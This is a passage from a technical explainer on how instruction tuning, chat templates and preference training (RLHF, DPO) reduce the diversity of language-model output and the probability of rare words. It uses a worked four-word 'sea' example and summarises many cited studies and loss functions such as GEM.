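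If the reference answer had used "pewter" instead, one training step would have raised the word's probability from 0.05 to 0.16. A rare word's probability rises a lot when the reference uses it and falls slightly when the reference uses another word.

In the example, training can change each logit independently. In a real network, the logits all depend on shared weights, so a training step on one sentence also changes the probabilities in many other contexts.

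### When the answers use a word less often

Over many steps, the change in a rare word's logit depends on how often the answers use the word. If word i is the reference word with frequency q(i), its logit changes on average by η(q(i) − p(i)). In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) call the difference between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities the prediction error.

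Imitating example answers lowers the probability of rare words if the answers use them less often than the base model expects from web text. With unlimited data, the model gets the lowest loss by matching the training answers, as in pretraining. Suppose the base model gives "pewter" a probability of 0.05, but only 1% of the training answers use it. Training will, on average, lower the probability until it reaches 0.01. An unusual word that the answers use more often than the base model expects would gain probability.

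Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, tested how training a model to imitate one narrow kind of text affects its predictions on other text. They trained GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 base models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers, using the ordinary next-token loss. To separate topic from style, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts. Some rewrites kept the structure but changed the subject to art, finance, education or software, while others kept the content but changed the style to casual speech or rap. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the original and rewritten texts.

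As training went on, biomedical topics and academic style became much more likely relative to the alternatives. The relative probability of rap fell more than that of casual speech, which is closer to an abstract. The models also became worse at predicting general web text, so the other kinds of writing lost probability in absolute terms too. Most of that loss came from the shift in topic and style, and only a small part from changes in factual knowledge.

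The shift was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, and the models learned it there from 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Later in the text, the shift was weaker but kept growing with more training. Adding some Wikipedia text to the training data reduced the shift only modestly. Zhang and Wu estimate that removing most of it would take a high proportion of general text, which would make training much more expensive.

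These models weren't trained on instructions, so the experiment shows what imitating narrow text can do but doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning. It also measured the probability of whole passages. A rap about kidney transplants differs from an abstract in nearly every word, and the results don't show how much of the drop in its probability came from unusual words.

### Changing the variety of the answers

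If a model matches its training answers, more varied answers should produce a more varied model. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They tuned copies of a 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 short stories each, divided equally among 48, 14 or 5 topics. A second set of experiments varied the number of narrator personas in the same way. Another model labelled the stories that the tuned models wrote. The variety of these stories followed that of the training stories, and models trained on fewer topics wrote about a less varied range of topics.

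Springer and colleagues also tuned their own base models on the instruction data from Tülu 3. The largest model's score for story variety, based on labels for features such as genre and location, fell from 8.56 to 6.88. Training made only one pass over the data, so a model can lose variety without training on the same answers repeatedly.

The team also found that models' output became less varied when they trained on more examples, and when they were better at predicting unseen answers from the same dataset. These results suggest that the example answers were narrower than the base model's own output and that the models learned this accurately. If the models were memorizing too few examples, more data should have made their output more varied. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger chat models generally wrote less varied ones. Springer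 and colleagues offer the same explanation for this pattern, since a larger model can match narrow data more closely.

As a further test, the researchers kept the model from learning which subjects the example answers covered. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. They also put tags before each answer during instruction tuning, but left them out of the loss. The model could then learn to write answers that fitted their tags without learning to prefer the tags in the dataset. When the largest model wrote tags before answering, its variety score was 8.30, compared with 6.88 after ordinary tuning. When it answered without writing tags first, it scored 7.01, so the wider choice of subjects depended on the tags.

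These experiments establish the link for topics and other features of stories, but Springer and colleagues did not measure individual words. The link should hold for words too, because the same loss applies to every token.

### One reference answer per prompt

Even if a dataset as a whole uses rare words as often as people do, it usually contains only one answer to each prompt. Suppose that people continue "The sea was" with the base model's frequencies and that a model learns only the answers it sees to this prompt. The table gives the average probability that two of its answers would be the same, and the chance that "pewter" is missing from its training answers:

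| Answers to the prompt | Two outputs the same | "Pewter" missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.6% |

Two people's answers match with probability 0.365, the sum of the squared answer frequencies. For a model trained on n answers, the average probability that two of its answers match is 0.365 + 0.635/n. A model trained on few answers is therefore too narrow, even though those answers are a fair sample.

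With only one example answer, "pewter" has a probability of 1 in one possible training set out of twenty and 0 in the rest, so its average probability is still 0.05. Using few answers therefore doesn't lower a rare word's average probability, but it makes the word's probability in any one model depend on which answers happened to be in the training set. If the training answer was "blue" and a person then writes "pewter", the model has given that word a probability of 0.

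Pretraining, like instruction tuning, usually shows only one continuation of each long context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that this matters less in pretraining because the dataset is so large. Instruction tuning uses far fewer examples and often repeats them. In their example, "I like coffee", the loss lowers the probability of "tea" because "coffee" is the word in the training answer, although "tea" would have been fine. Each further pass over the same answer lowers it again.

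In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether training on more human answers would correct the problem. They used three large opinion surveys in which many people with similar backgrounds had answered the same questions, and had four small chat models answer as a member of a given group. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After supervised training on more than about 3,000 human answers, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey.

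The fourth model started close to the human level, and training on a small sample made it worse. On one survey, its ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied. Training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

Imitation can therefore make a chat model more varied if the examples are more varied than the model. This is consistent with the finding by Springer and colleagues that more data reduced variety. In both cases, more training data brought the models' variety closer to that of the example answers. The survey answers varied widely, while the Tülu 3 answers varied less than a base model's writing.

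Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If C(q) and C(p) are the chances that two answers match for the training answers and for the model:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(q‖p)

The KL divergence on the right is how far the model's average loss is above the lowest possible loss. If that gap is 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. So if a model fits its training answers almost perfectly, its own answers can't be much less varied than those.

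The limit gives much less assurance that rare words kept their probability. If a model dropped "pewter" and divided its probability among the other three words in proportion, the chance of a match would rise only from 0.365 to 0.402. This increase of about 10% is roughly the margin within which the survey models ended. The survey models also chose from a short list of permitted answers, so the experiment could not test unlisted words.

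### The FLAN-style data hypothesis

FLAN-style data could lower the probability of rare words in both of these ways because it has short labels, fixed templates and single reference answers. For example, a template might ask for the sentiment of a film review. A person might call the review "scathing" or "lukewarm", but the dataset's answers are always "positive" or "negative". With enough training on thousands of such reviews, the probability of any other word in that position approaches zero.

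Translation examples have longer answers, but training on them also treats one good translation as the only correct one. If the reference translation uses "started", training lowers the probability of "began" and "commenced".

For a classification prompt, training is meant to lower the probability of words like "scathing", because the user wants a label. The hypothesis also requires the lower probabilities to carry over to prompts that allow many answers, such as a request for a story. This is plausible because the same weights process both kinds of prompt. But the network can also learn to tell the two kinds apart, and a training mixture that contains dialogue gives it examples of both.

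No published experiment seems to have varied FLAN-style data alone and measured the effect on variety or on the surprisal of unusual words. Several studies come close:

- *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (2023) found that a FLAN-T5 model did no better than the original T5 on a test of writing long texts. The paper speculates that FLAN's many classification answers are too short to help with long ones. The test didn't measure variety.
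- *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) compared FLAN with other instruction datasets, most of them cut to 50,000 examples. It scored how well the tuned models followed instructions, not how varied their answers were.
- Longpre and colleagues found that reversing examples, for instance by asking for a review that fits a label, was important for performance. Reversed examples have longer and more varied answers, so removing them would be a natural way to test the hypothesis. The published comparison concerns performance on tasks.

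The reading-time results for FLAN-T5 don't settle the question either. A direct test would tune two copies of a base model on the same FLAN questions, one with the original labels and one with full answers written by many people. It would then measure each copy's surprisal on unusual words in ordinary text. Because the labels are much shorter than full answers, the test would also have to match the amount of training.

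### Dialogue data from few sources

Dialogue answers are longer, but a small group of people may have written them. In the Aya dataset, which volunteers wrote in 65 languages, half of the languages had 15 annotators or fewer and Sindhi had only one active annotator, according to O'Connor's slides. If one person in fifty would use a certain word, there is a 74% chance that none of 15 randomly chosen annotators would. Guidelines that ask everyone for the same tone could narrow the vocabulary further. Both effects are reasonable guesses, but no study seems to have varied the number of annotators and measured the variety of the tuned model's output.

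Training on answers from another chat model can produce the same problem, even with far more data. A teacher model that samples at p = 0.9 would never write "pewter" in the sea example. A student trained on its answers would learn a probability near zero for the word, and more answers would only make the student match the teacher more closely.

The results from Schaffelder and Gatt and from the two Olmo 3 lines fit the idea that a wider range of teachers preserves more variety. Karouzos and colleagues report the largest losses on easier tasks that have one dominant method. If nearly all the training answers use that method, the model has few examples of the alternatives to imitate.

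### GEM, a loss that leaves room for alternatives

If ordinary cross-entropy removes variety by lowering the probability of every alternative word, a loss that lowers those probabilities less should preserve more variety. Li, Chen and colleagues designed such a loss, called GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization).

In its simplest form, GEM takes probability only from the model's most likely token, and stops when the reference token becomes the most likely. If the reference is "grey", GEM at first lowers only the probability of "blue", and doesn't lower that of "pewter". If the reference is "blue", nothing changes, because "blue" is already the most likely token. The model can then produce the reference answer by always picking its most likely token, even if that answer's probability isn't close to 1.

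The version that Li, Chen and colleagues used for training is more gradual. It adds a term to the loss for reference token y:

loss = −ln p(y) + Σ r(i) ln p(i)

Here r is a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution p. GEM makes r by raising each probability in p to the power 1/β and rescaling, and it treats r as fixed when calculating the gradient. Each step raises the logit of the reference token y by 1 − r(y) and lowers the logit of every other token i by r(i). When β is 1, r equals p and the step is the same as with cross-entropy. The main experiments used a β of 0.7.

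For the base model in the sea example, r is 0.59 for "blue", 0.28 for "calm", 0.11 for "grey" and 0.02 for "pewter". With "blue" as the reference, GEM lowers the logit of "pewter" by 0.02 instead of 0.05. The difference after one step is tiny, but GEM also slows down sooner. Once "blue" reaches a probability of 0.93, as in the last column of the first table, a cross-entropy step would raise its logit by another 0.067, and a GEM step by 0.015.

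#### How much variety GEM keeps

Li, Chen and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three passes over about 61,000 examples, with answers from GPT-4, Llama 2 chat models and others. The average entropy of the next-token distribution was 0.42 after ordinary training and 0.76 after training with GEM. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the input, gave 0.41 and 0.43, almost the same as ordinary training.

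The extra variety also helped the model solve more problems over repeated attempts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it solved 82.5% at least once in 100 attempts with GEM, compared with 75.5% with cross-entropy. Its success rate on a single attempt was nearly the same, at 32.6% with GEM and 32.7% with cross-entropy.

Ordinary tuning reduced variety only slightly compared with the original base model. The base model scored 73.6 on a measure based on Self-BLEU, where 100 is the most varied, compared with 71.1 after ordinary tuning and 75.4 after GEM. The base model saw five worked examples before each question, which may have limited its variety and made the loss from ordinary tuning look smaller.

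Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much larger losses when they tuned several models on Alpaca. The table shows Self-BLEU for the three that had been through pretraining only, where lower numbers mean more varied answers:

| | Base model | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B, stories | 11.4 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
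| OLMo 2 13B, stories | 12.3 | 24.5 | 15.9 | 13.2 |
| Pythia 12B, stories | 9.3 | 23.8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 12B, short prompts | 12.7 | 44.5 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B, short prompts | 13.9 | 45.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Pythia 12B, short prompts | 8.4 | 35.9 | 22.2 | 17.6 |

GEM prevented most of the increase on stories and somewhat more than half of it on short prompts. A judge model rated the GEM answers 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than the cross-entropy answers on a five-point scale. Klypa and Cherednichenko tuned six models for these two tests, and cross-entropy reduced variety in every case except Qwen3 8B on stories. That model had probably already been post-trained.

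Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. Klypa and Cherednichenko included it to test whether models neglect rare patterns in the training answers, and they take its success as support for that idea. But focal loss also makes the model less confident about common tokens, which would increase variety even if the model did not neglect rare patterns.

#### What GEM does to rare words

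The same pair prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to the model at temperature β. In effect, GEM trains a sharpened copy of the model to match the answers, and people then sample from the flatter original. This makes GEM look less like a way of protecting particular words.

With unlimited data, a GEM model would raise the frequencies in the training answers to the power β and rescale them. If the answers used the four sea words as often as the base model does, GEM would give them probabilities of 0.43, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.09, making "pewter" more likely than it is in the answers. An ordinary model that had learned the answers perfectly would give the same probabilities at a temperature of about 1.43.

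GEM can't restore a word that the answers never use, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. With unlimited data, it would flatten a narrow dataset's distribution but not bring back the base model's. In practice, training stops long before that point, so a GEM model can keep some probabilities from pretraining that cross-entropy would have removed. Klypa and Cherednichenko give the same explanation for why GEM's results can differ from those of raising the temperature after training. Comparing the two methods at equal entropy would show how much of GEM's variety comes from preserving the base model's alternatives.

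Some ways of adding variety favour the wrong words. Li, Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary cross-entropy with a direct reward for high entropy. That reward most strongly favours the least likely tokens, including thousands that make no sense in the context. When asked about the largest star in the galaxy, the model trained this way wrote about a documentary on Atlantis and inserted fragments of other languages and computer code. The GEM model also wrote about Atlantis, but in normal English.

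## Do the chat format and the first words cause the narrowing?

The chat format and the first words of an answer cause part of the narrowing. Chat models usually write more varied answers when researchers remove the chat template, and a base model's text can become more predictable when it begins with a few words from a chat model. But chat models predict ordinary human text less well than base models do even without a template, so post-training must change more than the way an answer begins.

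### How an opening could narrow an answer

Post-training could make unusual words rarer without changing how likely they are in any given style. Yang and colleagues suggest that base models can already write in a predictable, assistant-like style, and that post-training mainly gets them to use it by starting with words such as "Sure". Their idea builds on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mostly teaches a model which of its existing styles to use with people.

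Suppose someone asks for a description of the sea. "Pewter" has a probability of 0.005 at some point in the answer if the answer began like an assistant's, and 0.05 if it began in any other way. Two models share these probabilities and differ only in how they begin:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an assistant-like opening | 2% | 98% |
| "Pewter" after that opening | 0.005 | 0.005 |
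| "Pewter" after any other opening | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Pewter" overall | 0.049 | 0.006 |

The word's overall probability falls to about an eighth, although neither style has changed. If this were the whole explanation, a base model and its chat version would give "pewter" the same probability whenever they continued the same opening.

### Removing the chat template

A chat template's role markers come before every answer, so they could act as the cue for the assistant style. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested this by sending five chat models the same requests in two forms: with the full template, and as plain text with no markers. The weights stayed the same. The table shows the average embedding distance between ten answers to the same prompt:

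| | Story prompts, template | Story prompts, plain | Short stories, template | Short stories, plain | Questions, template | Questions, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction tuning | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
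| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Across nine tasks, outputs were more varied without the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons. In one test, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. Nearly all the headlines were about science when the template was used, but they also covered sport, health and politics when it was removed.

The team then tested two altered versions of the template. One kept the layout but replaced the special markers with meaningless ones. The other dropped the markers and kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Answers were much less varied with either version than with the bare request, so even a slight hint of a conversation seems to be enough to reduce variety. Over the first 50 tokens of an answer, the next-token distribution already had lower entropy with a template than without one.

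Some of the extra variety could come from misunderstanding. A chat model may treat a plain request as text to continue, which would make its answers more varied and less useful. Yun and colleagues' own training experiment helps to check this. They tuned a copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a template and tested it both with and without one. They tuned another copy on the same data with no template and tested it with none:

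| | Template in training and use | Template in training only | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, story prompts | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Variety, questions | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Variety, short stories (ROCStories) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Variety, short stories (Story Cloze) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 39% | 24% | 44% |

A model trained with the template did worse at math when the template was removed. But the copy trained without a template solved the most math problems and still gave varied answers to questions and story prompts, so misunderstood prompts can't explain all of the gain in variety.

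The results for short stories are less encouraging. On these two tasks, the copy with no template kept only 31% and 18% of the gain in the middle column, although Yun and colleagues describe the last two columns as about equally varied. One explanation is that any format, even a bare request, can become the cue if the tuning data always uses it.

Other changes helped less. Choosing at random among several chat templates hardly changed variety on most tasks, probably because all of them still looked like a conversation. Making a third of the tuning data plain text didn't help much either. In a separate test with a 3B Llama model, adding a request for creativity inside the template raised variety on story prompts from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for a plain prompt.

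Yun and colleagues found that the template narrows a chat model's answers. They didn't measure how varied the base models' answers were, so their results don't show how much of the gap between base and chat models the template accounts for.

### Supplying single words to a base model

If the assistant style already exists in the base model, a few well-placed words should bring it out. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the 70B base version of Llama 3 write most of each answer. Whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability, the 8B chat version supplied a single word, and the base model continued.

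The base model's branching factor dropped quickly on a set of general requests and more slowly, but still significantly, on the MMLU exam questions. Most of the supplied words came near the start of the answer, after which the base model was usually confident enough to continue without more of them. Since its weights never changed, the drop shows that a base model can write predictable text once it has the right context.

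The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The chat model supplied words where the base model was least sure, so the procedure itself removed some of the points with the most plausible next words. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, even in a base model. A fairer comparison would have another base model, or a person, supply words at the same points. If their words lowered the branching factor just as much, the assistant style would not be the reason for the drop.

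### How highly the base model ranks the chat model's words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied how often a base model would choose the same tokens as the chat model. In their method, token-rank analysis, the chat model first answers a question by always taking its most likely token. At each position, the researchers then give the base model the question and the answer so far, and check how highly it ranks the chat model's next token.

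Over 1,000 questions, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Lin and colleagues call the positions where the token ranked lower "shifted". Tokens at these positions mostly conveyed style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and the beginning of "Remember". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were usually the base model's first choice too. The two models also agreed more as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was, on average, among the base model's top five.

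This fits the idea that post-training mainly changes how an answer starts. But the analysis considers only the chat model's most probable token, so high agreement doesn't show that unusual words kept their probability. In the earlier sea example, "blue" is the most probable word for both the base model and chat model A, so the position would count as unshifted even though "pewter" has lost most of its probability.

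#### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

The share of shifted tokens depends on the type of training. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied Lin and colleagues' method to Qwen3-8B after further training on reasoning problems, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning:

| Rank in the starting model | First | Second or third | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
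| After supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning, many of the shifted words described a task, such as "requested" and "allowed". After reinforcement learning, more of them were words for calculation, such as "count" and "sum". However, Qwen3-8B appears to be a chat model already, so these results don't show what either method does to a base model.

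In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained from it, using next-token distributions instead of ranks. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to at most 0.69. On competition mathematics problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions after one form of reinforcement learning, and at more than 83% after another that limited each update less. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. All three kinds of training changed the distributions most near the start of an answer, but the changes from supervised fine-tuning continued throughout.

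Changing a few tokens can greatly change a model's accuracy. The team generated solutions with the base model but took the next token from the model trained by reinforcement learning wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the level of the trained model. In the opposite experiment, about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy back to 8%. The first few replacements had a measurable effect, but accuracy kept changing as the team replaced more tokens later in the solution. The opening therefore didn't fully determine accuracy, the outcome this experiment measured.

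Like the ranks, the divergence can fail to show the loss of rare words. A word whose probability falls from 0.001 to zero adds only about 0.0003 to the divergence, so many rare words could disappear at a position that still counts as unchanged.

#### When the change goes beyond the first words

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that how far the effect extends depends on how training updates the network. They tuned base models either by adjusting all the weights or by using LoRA, which learns a much smaller set of numbers to add to the weights. They then compared the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence with the rest.

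With LoRA, the tuned model differed from its base model mainly in that first 5%. With full tuning, the difference was larger overall and spread more evenly through the sentence. Larger instruction datasets barely affected the size of the change with LoRA. Lin and colleagues' chat models looked more like the LoRA models in this respect. Light tuning can therefore change mostly the opening words, but full instruction tuning in these experiments also changed much of what followed.

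### Three hand-written rules

The changes needed to make a base model answer requests can be very simple. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base version of Llama 2 7B, without any training. The rules give every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into a second distribution. The combined model multiplies the two:

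p(w) = p_base(w) × p_rules(w) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the products over the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. The second changes the scores of the same 15 words and symbols at every step. For example, it lowers the scores of "I", "We" and "should", which the base model often used to begin a mistaken refusal. The third penalizes any token that has already appeared in the answer.

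A judge model compared answers from the plain base model and the rule-based model with answers from a version of Llama 2 7B tuned on about 1,000 instructions. The base model won 2.4% of its comparisons and the rule-based model won 24.4%, where 50% would mean equal quality. All three rules contributed, since removing any one of them lowered the rule-based model's win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

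The rules don't depend on the content of a request, so the base model must already have had much of the ability to answer one. Unless "blue" or "pewter" is among the 15 or has already appeared, the rules multiply both probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. A model can therefore start to follow instructions without any direct penalty on unusual words.

Hewitt and colleagues measured the quality of answers but not their variety, so the experiment doesn't show whether the combined model's text was narrower than the base model's. The rule against repetition would also push the combined model towards new words, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary instruction tuning to do that.

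Another experiment by Hewitt and colleagues suggests how the first words can determine the rest of an answer. They tuned base models on one narrow task at a time. Models tuned only on poems or mathematics problems still gave ordinary answers to most other requests, but a model tuned on 1,000 chess games replied to almost everything with a chess game, even a question about how US states got their names. They suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. Once a model has learned to start with "1. e4", the rest of the game is the natural continuation.

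### Turning off the reasoning format

If a format keeps a model's style narrow, removing the format should restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the Olmo 3 Think models, which normally write out their reasoning before they answer. They began each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to the answer. They tested the versions after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on all 15 tasks.

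Variety in meaning stayed almost the same at every stage. The largest reported exception was on story prompts, where the average embedding distance rose by 0.046, about 14% of the 0.34 that the final Think model had lost compared with the base model. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about form, the distance rose by 0.025, recovering about 16% of the loss.

The change of format left the models' answers about as alike as before, although it affected the models in other ways. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school mathematics and by 32 on one set of programming problems. On mathematics, the answers also contradicted each other more often, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to a wider range of wrong answers.

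Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, not the output format. Their result supports this for the reasoning section, but they left the chat template in place, and an empty reasoning section also strongly signals that an assistant's answer comes next. The researchers acknowledge that the models had little practice with this arrangement, so the test may understate the effect that changing the format could have.

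The effects of weights and format are also not fully separate, since role markers narrow a chat model's answers because of how training changed its weights. Yun and colleagues removed a cue that the models had learned to rely on, while Karouzos and colleagues kept that cue and removed a later part of the format, so their results can both be right.

### How much the format explains

The template causes more of the narrowing in some models and tasks than in others. In Yun and colleagues' tests, removing the template roughly doubled the variety of short stories for three of the five models, but raised the variety of answers to story prompts by only 18% to 37%.

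Jang and colleagues' tests of random choice allow a rough comparison with base models. After instruction tuning, the choices of both Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B were further from the requested odds. By their figures, switching from a plain prompt to the usual chat prompt accounts for about a quarter of that increase in Qwen2.5 7B and about a twentieth in OLMo 2 7B. The two prompts also differed in whether they included worked examples, so even these shares may not be due to the chat template alone.

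Human text is a harder test of the hypothesis because it normally has neither a template nor an assistant-like opening. In the example with two openings, the base and chat models would predict this text equally well. Real chat models predict it worse than their base models do, even in the middle of sentences, and Li and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text did not eliminate the difference. Post-training must therefore also change predictions outside the assistant style.

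A more direct test would give a base model and its chat version the same two openings, one from a novel and one in an assistant's style, and compare the probabilities of the unusual words that follow. If the models differ only in how often they produce the assistant's opening, that would support the format explanation. If the chat model also gives unusual words less probability than the base model does after the novel's opening, that loss would have to come from some other change in the weights.

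## Why does preference training favour the common answer?

Preference training favours common answers partly because raters tend to like familiar text. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer can also lower the probability of other uncommon answers, and the usual training settings turn small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. Rewarding good answers isn't enough to narrow the range of answers, because the standard objective leaves the relative probabilities of equally good answers unchanged.

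### The best distribution under a KL penalty

RLHF rewards a model for answers that score well and charges it for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model it started from. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and R(y) is the reward. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets its price. (This β has nothing to do with the one in GEM.)

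To find the best distribution, imagine adding a tiny amount of probability to answer y. Per unit of probability, the objective changes by R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β. At the optimum this value must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the result. Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

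where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the reference distribution with each answer multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

When two answers are compared, Z cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the resulting ratio:

ln( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

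If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives 80% of its probability to the four sea words, in their usual proportions, and 20% to words that make no sense. A reward of 1 for the four words and 0 for the rest, with a small β, removes the nonsense words. The probability of "pewter" then rises from 0.04 to 0.05, and "blue" is still ten times as likely. For "pewter" to become less likely relative to "blue", either "blue" must get a higher reward or training must fail to reach this optimum.

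### Raters' taste for familiar text

"Blue" could earn a higher reward simply because it is the more familiar word. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met often, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Their model of the reward is

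R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + ε

The first term is the answer's true quality. The second measures how typical the answer is, using its log-probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise that doesn't depend on the answer. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp( R_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution. If the four sea words are equally good, their probabilities depend only on γ:

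| | γ = 1 (no bias) | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.554 | 0.685 | 0.879 |
| calm | 0.30 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 0.114 |
| grey | 0.15 | 0.123 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| pewter | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

The column for γ = 2 shows chat model A from the original sea example, which squared the base model's probabilities. Typicality bias produces that model when α equals β. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. The bias matters most for requests with many equally good answers, such as jokes and stories, because it then decides which answer is preferred.

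Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and estimated how strongly helpfulness depended on the answers' average log-probability per token (α). Raters preferred the more typical of two equally correct answers. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from the base version of GLM 4.5.

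However, one of two equally correct answers can be clearer or more complete than the other, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect real differences in quality that the correctness ratings didn't measure.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula for γ, so the test supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, summed over its tokens, but the test used the average per token. Suppose β is 0.1, on the same scale as the ratings, and two 100-token answers differ only in using "blue" or "pewter", with the "blue" answer ten times as likely in the reference model. Putting α = 0.57 directly into the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would make the "blue" answer about five million times as likely as the other. If raters respond to the average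 per token, the exponent is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or about 1.06, and the "blue" answer is only about 11 times as likely.

The formula also uses the same model to measure typicality and to set the KL penalty. In practice, the reference model for the penalty is usually instruction-tuned and may already be narrower than the base model. If raters' tastes follow the base model's probabilities, the optimum is the instruction-tuned distribution multiplied by a power of the base model's. This would still favour common words, but it would not be simply a sharpened version of either model's distribution.

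Based on their theory, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers with their probabilities. The success of this remedy can't confirm that raters caused the narrowing, because the remedy could also help if instruction tuning had caused it.

### Pushing down rejected answers

Preference training can narrow the range of a model's answers even if raters don't prefer familiar text. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but it works by raising the log-probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a side effect of lowering the log-probability of rejected answers, called the squeezing effect.

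Suppose a single training step lowers the log-probability of "pewter", with a step size of 1. The changes are the reverse of those in instruction tuning, so the logit of "pewter" falls by 0.95, and those of "blue", "calm" and "grey" rise by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. The last column shows what happens if raters reject "blue" instead:

| | Before | After rejecting "pewter" | After rejecting "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
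| blue | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.324 |
| calm | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.433 |
| grey | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.186 |
| pewter | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.056 |

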